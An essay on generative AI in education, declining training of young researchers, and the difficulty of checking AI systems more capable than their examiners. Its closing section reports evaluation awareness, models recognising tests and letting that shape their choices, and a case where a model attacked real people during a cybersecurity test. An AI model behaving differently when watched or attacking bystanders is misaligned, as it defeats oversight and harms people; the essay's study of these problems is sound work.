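*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with short trials. It used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12, who started using AI at different times. Scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent within six months of a student starting to use AI, but the full loss on entrance exams took about two years to appear. The Decoder reports that the researchers think short studies miss the long-term harm.

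The Chinese results also support the calculator optimists a little. The monthly exams showed serious damage within half a year, so if calculators had caused similar damage, some of the year-long trials should have detected it.

### Is AI the same kind of tool?

Sam Altman has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words". The linguist Rodriguez Louro objects to the phrase in *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’* (2025), and recalls a panel on AI in education where one speaker asked what the big deal was, since AI was like a calculator and "just a tool".

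Osano's answer to that speaker is that calculators were safe because students learned the basics first and the machine took over only a narrow part of the work. AI differs from a calculator in two ways, which Osano calls scope and legibility.

AI and calculators differ in scope, meaning how much of the work the machine can do. Suppose a pupil has to paint a wall of 31 square metres, and one tin of paint covers 12. With a calculator, she has to realise that this is a division problem, type in 31 ÷ 12, and work out from the answer, 2.58, that she should buy three tins. She has to learn everything except the division, because the calculator can't do the rest. A chatbot given the same question answers "three tins" and explains why. At university, students with calculators still had to learn to formulate models, construct proofs and explain results themselves, but AI can attempt all of these.

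Legibility is how easily the user can tell when the machine is unreliable for a task. A calculator is reliable at its narrow job and does nothing outside it. AI can be wrong about almost anything while sounding as confident as when it is right, and a novice often can't tell the difference. Voinea and colleagues make much the same objection, but they treat the polish of AI's answers and the uncertainty about whether those answers are right as two separate differences between AI and calculators.

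The objection is persuasive, but it slightly oversimplifies the history. Learning the basics first was one safe approach, but the English Calculator-Aware Number project found another by teaching mental arithmetic alongside calculators. Osano also writes that students can still learn the basics before using AI, and that AI removes only the protection that came from the calculator's narrow limits. That seems optimistic, since a child with a chatbot at home can have it do the work before learning any of the basics.

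*With a Thermomix You Lose the Ability to Cook* (Rummel, Nachtigall and Panadero, 2026) instead compares AI to the Thermomix, a German kitchen machine that chops, kneads and steams, and can guide its owner through a recipe step by step. It replaces several appliances and a shelf of cookbooks, much as AI replaces a search engine, a translator and a grammar checker. An owner can follow the instructions and never learn to cook, while an experienced cook can use the manual settings to attempt harder dishes.

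The comparison with cooking captures the scope of AI better than the calculator does, but it has problems too. People find out that a recipe is bad when they taste the food, whereas a bad explanation can seem convincing. People also usually cook because they want the meal, while a teacher who sets an essay on the causes of the First World War wants students to learn by writing it and has no need for the essay itself.

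### What happens to the objection as AI improves

As AI becomes more accurate, legibility matters less, because there are fewer errors for a novice to miss. The chatbot in the Turkish school trial was often wrong. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), some of the 318 university students were given a later model, GPT-4o, which answered nearly all of the Python assignment correctly. Current models are better still. Osano's evidence on error rates dates from 2023, which is partly why the paper makes legibility seem a bigger problem on ordinary coursework than it now is.

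In the experiment by Yi and colleagues, students who simply adopted the AI's answers gained little on the unaided exam compared with students who had no AI, even though the answers were accurate. The calculator record should have led us to expect this, since the third graders who read multiplication answers from a calculator learned less even though those answers were always right.

Accuracy may even remove an opportunity to learn. In a second course, on game theory, the AI made more mistakes, and the students who caught and corrected them tended to do well on the exam, though they may have been stronger students to begin with. Students in the Python course had almost no AI mistakes to correct.

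Students also get less warning that copying isn't working when errors are rare. If a system is right 99 percent of the time, a student who copies 20 answers has an 82 percent chance of getting them all right.

Meanwhile, the point about scope gets stronger. Osano lists formulating problems and judging which method to try among the abilities that optimists expect AI to leave to people. That was a reasonable hope in 2024, but Seale puts AI's mathematical ability above that of top human researchers by the spring of 2026. AI can now do every part of a school or undergraduate mathematics course, so students will learn to set up problems themselves only if a teacher insists or they want to.

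Students don't always hand over as much work as a tool's scope allows. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, read the chat logs from their experiment with American undergraduates. Of the students who used AI, 61 percent used it only for help such as explanations, 9 percent used it only to do the work for them, and 27 percent did both. In China, by contrast, about 80 percent of AI users seemed to be having AI do their homework, judging by their high scores and exceptionally short completion times.

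These measures differ, but the gap is large, and the settings probably explain much of it. The American students were in a supervised room for a fixed session, and their pay depended on how well they did, so they had little reason to finish early. A 14-year-old with homework in nine subjects has a strong reason to finish quickly.

### A calculator can't teach

The best reply to Osano is that AI's scope also allows it to teach. A calculator only shows 2.58, while a chatbot can explain why two tins aren't enough, ask the pupil to try a bigger wall, or find the step where she went wrong. Osano grants this, and says that whether AI supplies the answer or makes the student work for it depends on its design.

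Decent evidence supports the reply. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 randomised trials that compared students who had AI with students who didn't. They counted only results from tests taken without AI. The average effect was +0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. That would put the average student who had learned with AI at about the 58th percentile of students who had learned without it.

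The Chinese students may have done so much worse because they spent less time studying. Contractor and Reyes separate how much a student learns in an hour from how many hours the student puts in. In their own experiment, everyone had the same 35 minutes, and students with AI spent more of that time reading and searching and less of it writing. They scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. In China, the average time spent on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. AI could easily help students learn more per hour and also lead them to study for fewer hours.

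But time can't be the whole explanation. Chinese students who used AI but spent about as long on homework as non-users still had small losses, although we would expect a gain based on the trials. The Chinese study was also not an experiment. A student who is losing interest in school may start using AI and get worse marks for the same reason, which would make AI look more harmful than it is.

### Five predictions

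Someone who knew the calculator record well in November 2022 could have made several specific predictions about AI. Five of them can now be checked, at least roughly.

| Prediction | With calculators | With AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Aided scores rise more than unaided ones | +0.64 aided, +0.14 unaided | Held: +0.76 aided, −0.06 unaided in programming courses |
| Novices are most at risk | Pupils who knew few number facts learned less | Partly held: students who know more gain more, but the youngest have changed their habits least |
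| Teaching design matters more than access | Good results often came with new materials and methods | Mostly held: guiding students' use of AI helped in four of six experiments |
| Policy swings without waiting for evidence | Rules reversed for over thirty years | Held: some bans lasted only months |
| Average effects on unaided tests are small | −0.02 to +0.14 for arithmetic | About right in trials, probably wrong for homework |

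The programming figures come from *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026), which combined ten studies with 1,069 participants. Only three of the studies let students use AI in the exam, so the 0.76 is a rough estimate, but the gap is even wider than it was for calculators. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) describes a similar result among undergraduates, who gave each other better feedback on their work with AI's help but lost much of the improvement when the help stopped.

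However, this prediction would hold for nearly any tool that does part of the task, and for help from another person. Its success is a good reason to insist on unaided tests, but it does little to show that AI resembles a calculator in particular.

The prediction about novices depends on what "novice" means. Yi and colleagues recruited students who had not studied the subject before, and those with more of the relevant background tended to benefit more from AI. They were also more likely to try a problem before asking the AI or to check its reply. These habits accounted for about 19 percent of the link between prior knowledge and exam scores in game theory, and about 32 percent in Python. Knowing more seems to help people use AI well, but most of the advantage in exam scores has some other source.

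The young children whom calculator critics wanted to protect seem to be the least affected by AI so far, presumably because fewer of them use it on their own. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time students spent on problems they could paste into a chatbot fell, relative to other problems, by 27 percent in college, 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school. They found no detectable change in fifth grade.

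The prediction holds up best for novices, meaning people who know little about the topic they are studying, whatever their age or grades. The losses in China were especially large among high achievers, perhaps because they had been learning more from their own work.

Researchers have better evidence about teaching design for AI than they ever had for calculators. In the calculator projects, nobody could separate the effect of the machine from that of the new lessons. In the six experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected, researchers compared students who had the same AI and varied only how they guided its use. In a small one by Hou and colleagues, undergraduates reviewed construction engineering material. Those who used AI with a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than students who had only lecture slides, while those who used the same AI without guidance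 scored 0.09 higher.

Not every kind of guidance works. In one exception, students learned no more from a specially built programming tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice discouraged students from pasting in questions but didn't raise their exam scores. A headteacher could have learned from the calculator record that design would matter, but not which design to choose.

Policy moved quickly, as anyone would have guessed. *More than Model Documentation* (Tan and Subramonyam, 2023) describes school districts that blocked ChatGPT and then dropped the bans when they proved ineffective. One of the two British universities that Simkute and colleagues studied published its guidance in March 2023, months before the Turkish school trial began. Moving this quickly wasn't necessarily wrong, because students were already using ChatGPT and a university can't wait three years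 for trial results before it sets exam rules.

The prediction of small effects matters most because it is close to a numerical version of the reassuring argument. The prediction has done well if we consider only the trials. The calculator figure of +0.14 is well within the plausible range for AI, and the programming studies found almost no average effect on unaided tests.

The problem is ordinary homework, where both the Chinese study and Rismanchian and colleagues found losses. The latter estimated that college students' odds of a correct answer on supervised tests fell by 25 percent, though this rests on only 6,698 answers and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. But the same method showed the odds rising by 85 percent on unsupervised tests, and this contrast is hard to explain without AI.

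This does not show that AI is worse than calculators were. Calculator researchers ran supervised trials, and they have no comparable study of how two years of using calculators at home affected children's arithmetic. Such a study might have made the calculator record less reassuring too.

AI may also affect students in ways that did not show up in the calculator trials. Pupils who used calculators liked mathematics slightly more, and the undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment enjoyed their task about 11 percent more when they could use AI. But *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people in which AI help at first improved performance on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. When people no longer had that help, they did worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that they had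 come to expect immediate answers. The calculator meta-analyses measured how pupils felt about mathematics, which is a poor guide to how long they would keep working on a problem they couldn't do.

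## Will enough people still train as researchers?

Nobody knows yet, but the early signs are worrying. Many young mathematicians think they are now less likely to stay in research, fewer American students are taking computer science, and employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. None of this amounts to a shortage of experts so far. But a student who starts university in 2026 would normally finish a doctorate around 2035, so a shortage would take years to appear and to fix.

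Even if AI did no harm to anyone's learning, a society could run short of experts because talented 22-year-olds might see what AI can do and choose another career, such as dentistry. A school trial that tests whether pupils learn less algebra with a chatbot can't measure this effect.

### How people become researchers

Mathematics is a useful case because AI has gone further in mathematical research than in most fields. David Glickenstein's *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the usual parts of a doctorate, including courses, problem sets, written and oral exams, seminars and a dissertation. Students begin with routine problems that their teachers can already solve. By working through them, they learn the techniques and how it feels to be sure of a proof that turns out to be wrong.

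Next, a supervisor or an older student gives them a small, new problem to work on. One mathematician, in a survey described below, recalled writing a first paper because an older student needed some "simple but tedious" computations. The mathematician learned a lot from the work, and the older student remained a mentor for the rest of the doctorate.

Independent judgement comes last. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Koberda, 2026) describes it as knowing which conjectures are interesting, where the real difficulty in a problem lies, and which arguments are weak. People gain it from failed attempts and from time with others who have it.

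AI can now do the routine problems and much of the small, supervised research. An MIT committee (2026) found that AI could already complete many of the problems and assignments in the university's classes. In February, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) compared AI in mathematics to "an early career graduate student". By late July, Anthropic's model Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing idea in algebra. Howlett (2026) writes in *The summer AI ate math* that a few months earlier, a result like that would have been enough to win a young mathematician a coveted job. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems' answers to ten difficult problems, and that seven of the problems got a passing grade across the systems.

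Judgement is harder to assess. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect people will still have to decide which questions matter, though they concede that AI may eventually do this better too.

Students can still do work that AI can do, just as children still learn to multiply. But nobody needs a child's answer to 7 × 8, whereas a supervisor who gives a student a small research problem usually wants the result too, so the student's training has been partly a by-product of useful work. If AI can produce the result in an hour, a supervisor who gives the problem to a student does so only for the student's benefit, and waits months for the result. Some MIT instructors told the committee that they were considering using AI agents as research assistants instead of hiring undergraduates. The committee objected, calling the apparent inefficiency of research at MIT "a feature,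 not a bug" and saying that research there is also an apprenticeship.

Some advisers are also encouraging students to stop studying and practising mathematics the old way, according to *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for mathematics students. The guide counters that these advisers know a lot of mathematics but no more than their students about how to learn it now that AI exists.

Students who do the work themselves in order to learn may be at a disadvantage in the job market. One doctoral student in the survey avoided AI for this reason and noted that students who used it had more publications. Koberda argues that a good thesis no longer shows that its author is an expert, since a reader can't tell whether the author did the thinking. Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to rely more on talks, discussion and oral exams when they hire. That would help students who avoid AI in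 order to learn, but only if hiring committees adopt the change.

### What young mathematicians plan to do

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey by three graduate students at MIT. They collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after a doctorate) at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85 percent of the respondents were graduate students. When asked whether the chance that they would continue in academic mathematics had gone up or down over the last couple of months, 69.9 percent said down.

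The article leaves most of its other percentages in charts. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, give some of them:

| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job, which can become permanent | 76% harder | 7% easier |
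| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |

The 70 percent figure counts young mathematicians whose chance of staying fell by any amount, whether from 95 to 90 percent or from 60 to 10, so it doesn't show how many are leaving. Radar Digital reports that 81 percent had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8 percent, or about 20 people, had decided to do so. Another 56 percent were undecided.

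The sample wasn't random either. Brandenberger and two co-authors sent the form to friends and colleagues, who passed it on through department mailing lists and group chats. People anxious about AI were probably keener to fill it in. The three call the survey an informal temperature check and warn that their own views may have affected it. But almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated papers on open problems, so opinion may well have become gloomier since.

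Respondents also weren't asked why they would or wouldn't stay. AI was surely on their minds, since the survey was about AI, but young scientists have other worries. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) describes a survey that researchers sent to more than 13,000 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine, after postdocs told them that uncertainty about funding and government policy was affecting their decisions. Neither survey measures the number of doctoral places, which would fall if universities cut funding, even if just as many people wanted to apply. One mathematician worried that administrators would compare a postdoc at $40,000 a year with $2,000 worth of AI use and choose the cheaper one.

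In the comments that Brandenberger and colleagues published, most people who mentioned their plans were waiting. One intended to ignore the problem for now but be ready to change careers. Another wondered about studying something more applied, and a third was thinking of moving into AI safety. A fourth would leave unless mathematicians found a new way to work alongside AI.

Some senior mathematicians suggest that people could concentrate on understanding and explaining the proofs that AI finds. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports on a survey that calls this "proof digestion", and more than half of the respondents would not want a career in which it was the main creative work. This matters for the supply of people who can scrutinise AI, because society may need them to do work close to proof digestion. Many respondents went into mathematics to discover things, and they may not stay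 to review someone else's discoveries, especially if nobody offers them a permanent job.

### Junior jobs

Many experts learn their trade in a first job rather than a doctorate. The best-known evidence on these jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payroll records first released in August 2025. The latest revision uses data on millions of workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

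The 19 percent is the gap between young people's employment in the more exposed occupations and in the others, not the share of their jobs that disappeared. Since November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the others. If both groups of occupations started at 100, they would now be at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19 percent below 110.

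Critics suggested that rising interest rates could explain the gap, because firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap kept growing long after rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

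In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists themselves list several objections that are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, so the pattern probably isn't limited to one payroll company's customers.

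The most worrying finding for the supply of experts is that the gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because they dismissed those they had. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice and mentoring. But today's experienced workers got that practice in junior jobs. A firm that stops training juniors saves money now and can hope to hire people trained elsewhere, but this works only if other firms keep training them.

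Most of these jobs are very different from research, though. If companies hire fewer young customer service staff, we learn very little about how many people will be able to examine an AI system in 2035.

### Computer science degrees

Computer science is more relevant, because many people who study AI systems come from it. The number of undergraduates in computer and information science at American four-year colleges fell by 8.1 percent in the 2025–26 academic year, from 659,700 to 606,100, according to DoNews' *美国高校计算机专业选课人数二十年来首次下滑* (2026). The same brief cites research by Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, who found the first drop in computer science course enrolments in about twenty years. The research didn't establish that AI caused the drop.

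Individual colleges had bigger falls. Stanford awarded 70 fewer computer science bachelor's degrees in 2026 than the year before, a drop of almost 14 percent, as Bensen reports in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* (2026). At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, undergraduate enrolment in the subject rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555 a year later, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). The same article reports that Carleton College in Minnesota had 73 seniors majoring in computer science but only 34 juniors.

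Even after the fall, Tennessee had nearly twice as many computer science students as in 2015. Some of those who stayed away may have cared more about getting a well-paid job than about understanding computers, and few of them would have become researchers. Others may be learning the subject without majoring in it. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that enrolment in the major is declining even as interest spreads. A biologist who takes two programming courses is useful, but probably couldn't work out why a language model is misbehaving.

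### Why there may still be enough experts

AI could bring some people into research sooner. Respondents to the mathematics survey said they understood papers faster and no longer had to wait for a supervisor to answer every question. One felt less daunted by unsolved problems because AI always suggested somewhere to start. But the same person had missed some obvious observations because AI hadn't suggested them, and wrote that with five ideas on offer "it's hard to keep looking for a 6th".

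The biggest gains may go to people who have no experts nearby. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026), a debate about the future of the profession, Alex Kontorovich expects that a gifted student in India will be able to learn advanced mathematics from an AI system at a public library. But he thinks most people lack the drive to learn this way and will want human teachers and classmates. His main evidence is how much children disliked remote lessons during the pandemic.

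Kontorovich also argues that society will keep its mathematicians even if AI alone can solve any problem that people and AI could solve together. He claims that people who can think deeply will have richer lives, and that mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to do so. Some people will therefore want to study it, and to learn it from human experts. He predicts that universities that keep their mathematics departments will do better in the long run than those that close them, and that others will notice.

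This is a decent argument that mathematics won't die out, but it doesn't show that there will be enough mathematicians. It would hold even if only a few hundred enthusiasts remained. Kontorovich is also willing to suppose that all outside funding for human research disappears, in which case the number of experts would very likely fall. Thomas Koberda worries more about timing. If universities take decades to discover that closing departments was a mistake, there may be nobody left to teach the next generation. Kontorovich compares such mistakes to telling children they needn't learn their times tables because machines can multiply, and says those children suffered for it. He gives no evidence for this, and most calculator trials did not test it.

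Demand for people who can evaluate AI may grow as AI does more. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. DeepTech reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The machine check shows that the proof is correct, but people still want to know why it works. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere soon began writing a human-readable version.

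In October the Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, also announced $15 million for such work, to be spent on workshops, checking AI-assisted results and setting standards. One scholar pointed out that this would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, so it won't replace many of the permanent jobs that young mathematicians fear losing.

AI safety could employ some of them, and Etingof and Gerovitch call it a promising direction. Newcomers can join through a doctorate, a job at an AI company or a programme such as MATS, which pairs them with experienced researchers for a few months. Programmes like MATS can respond much faster than universities, but they mostly build on technical skills people already have, so they depend on the same supply of graduates. A mathematician who leaves a university for AI safety adds to the people examining AI today, but if many of the best leave,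 universities will have fewer people to train their successors.

### The generation that grew up with calculators

A popular reply is that children who used calculators grew up to build modern AI, so calculators didn't stop them. One respondent to the mathematics survey made the milder point that calculators never stopped anyone who wanted to understand mathematics from taking the time to do so.

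Many of the engineers behind today's chatbots went to school when calculators were cheap and common, so calculators did not end advanced technical work. But some of the most important ideas came from people educated earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop the methods for training neural networks, finished his first degree in 1970, the year before the Bowmar Brain pocket calculator went on sale.

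The younger ones mostly didn't learn arithmetic on calculators either. American fourth graders in 1990 rarely had free use of a calculator in class, and pupils in Korea had to wait even longer for it. Those fourth graders were about 42 when ChatGPT came out. So most of the people who built modern AI learned arithmetic first and used calculators later, as the critics wanted.

We also can't infer much about everyone else from their success, because a field like AI needs so few people. Suppose it needs 10,000 researchers and 40,000 people in a generation could do the work. If calculators had halved the number of capable people, there would still be 20,000 candidates for 10,000 jobs, and the field would look healthy. We would also need to know what the same generation would have achieved without calculators, which nobody can find out.

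The biggest problem with the argument is that calculators took over very little of a researcher's training. A supervisor in 1995 who wanted someone to prove a minor result still had to find a student, explain the problem and wait, because a calculator was almost no help with the proof.

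## What would it take to scrutinise AI systems more capable than their examiners?

Examiners have to know what they are checking for, but they don't have to be better than an AI system at everything it does. The expertise they need depends on the task. Software can do much of the work of checking a result, such as a mathematical proof. Measuring what a system can do still takes skilled people, and the cost is rising fast. Judging how a system behaves is probably the hardest, partly because the best models now often identify their situation as a possible test.

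### Checking a result

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error, a mistake that students also make in algebra.

If each manuscript took a specialist a week to check, one person would need about 15 years to check them all, and nobody specialises in every field they cover. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion". The problem is older than AI. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result.

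A *proof checker* is software that verifies each step of a proof written in formal code. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean. About 45 percent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three that were withdrawn did not. People will have to check the roughly 400 manuscripts without code by reading them, unless someone writes the code.

If Lean accepts a proof, every step follows from the definitions, barring a bug in Lean itself, which has had at least one that mattered. But Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one its author meant to prove. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard writes two lines of Lean that appear to state this for all natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as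 a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Lean would never accept a proof of that statement, so this slip does little harm. A slip that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the code required a and b to be equal. The theorem would then be only that 2aⁿ never equals cⁿ, which a good undergraduate can prove, and Lean would accept the proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof of "Fermat's Last Theorem" would be badly misled.

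Something a little like this happened in October. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but it published the code alongside the papers, and a reader in a hurry might assume that the two matched.

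A Lean expert can usually compare a formal statement with the one in the paper quite easily. This takes far less ability than finding the proof, which is encouraging for people who worry about keeping up with AI. But some statements are very long, and stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the standard library. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is spread across many papers. About 5,600 lines of Axiom's code contain the definitions that matter, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all those definitions carefully.

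He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense, because a wrong definition in such a complicated theorem would probably have made it false, and therefore impossible to prove. Still, the proof is only indirect evidence of what the theorem says.

Examiners also need powerful computers. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard tried to run its 13 million lines on his own machine and ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for the code until he had seen it run, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An examiner who knew as much mathematics but had no access to such a machine couldn't have run the proof.

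Software is even less help in deciding whether a result matters. People have to decide which of 372 answers deserve a place in textbooks and which are curiosities. They also have to organise the formal code so that others can build on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they are alarmed by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

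Mathematics is also the most favourable case. In most subjects the examiner still has to follow the argument, because nobody can write a few lines of code that state exactly what it means for a drug to be worth its side effects, or for a history of the First World War to be fair.

### Measuring what a system can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. A model with a *time horizon* of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure has been doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

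One difficulty is that a test cannot measure a model's ability precisely if the model can do nearly every task in it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described this problem in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly everything in the test, which had too few very long tasks to distinguish a 10-hour model from a 60-hour one. Similarly, an arithmetic test cannot rank strong pupils who all get every sum right.

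The obvious solution is to write harder tasks, but their difficulty has to be measured by timing people who attempt them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

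If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times as long in a year. Tasks long enough to match would each take a specialist 320 hours, or two months of full-time work, and the set of 50 would need 32,000 hours. That would take sixteen people working full-time a year, and by then the test would be out of date.

Those specialists also have to be able to do the tasks themselves, which is easy to overlook because METR uses people's times only to measure the length of tasks. If programmers stop working without AI, it will become hard to find anyone who can show how long a task takes a person, much as researchers already struggle to find comparison groups of students who don't use chatbots.

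The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold.

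*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, since an error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Examiners can therefore say with some confidence how fast AI is improving on these tasks, but much less about what a given model can do today, which is what someone deciding whether it is safe to release needs to know.

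Many important tasks have no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that its staff scored the results and considered none of them useful. METR also found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are mildly comforting, since designing a good test is part of what examiners do. But METR relied on experienced researchers to read and judge the work, which is slow and works only while those researchers are better judges than the model. METR's staff may mark a future model's test as useless if it is cleverer than anything they would have thought of.

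Examiners may also have to keep most of what they learn to themselves. METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. That may be a good reason, but without the evidence other experts can't check METR's reasoning, however much they know.

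### Judging how a system behaves

A capable system can do things that nobody asked for, and developers can't yet guarantee that it won't. Examiners check for this by looking at what the system did and at the reasoning it wrote down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls a system *monitorable* to the extent that examiners can tell from such evidence whether it is working as intended (*Technical primer*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

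One cause is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that such a model may look safer in testing than it is. In 96 percent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported that earlier models could already tell tests from real use when prompted to do so.

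Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs. If the runs are typical of real use, examiners can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3 percent of the time. But if the model behaved well in 960 of those runs only because it identified them as likely tests, just the other 40 are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. From 40 good runs, examiners can't rule out, at the same confidence level, that it misbehaves 7 percent of the time.

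That is the pessimistic reading, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested and then do what it would have done anyway. The 96 percent figure doesn't show how often suspicion changed a model's behaviour. A figure from Anthropic comes closer. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal workings, and a judge then scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models.

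cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives almost no estimate of what those choices were or how much they changed. This is a reasonable complaint, since a model that is extra careful in tests and one that is extra reckless in them would both count towards the 43 percent, and only the first would make the tests too optimistic.

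The institute had to deal with the second kind. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

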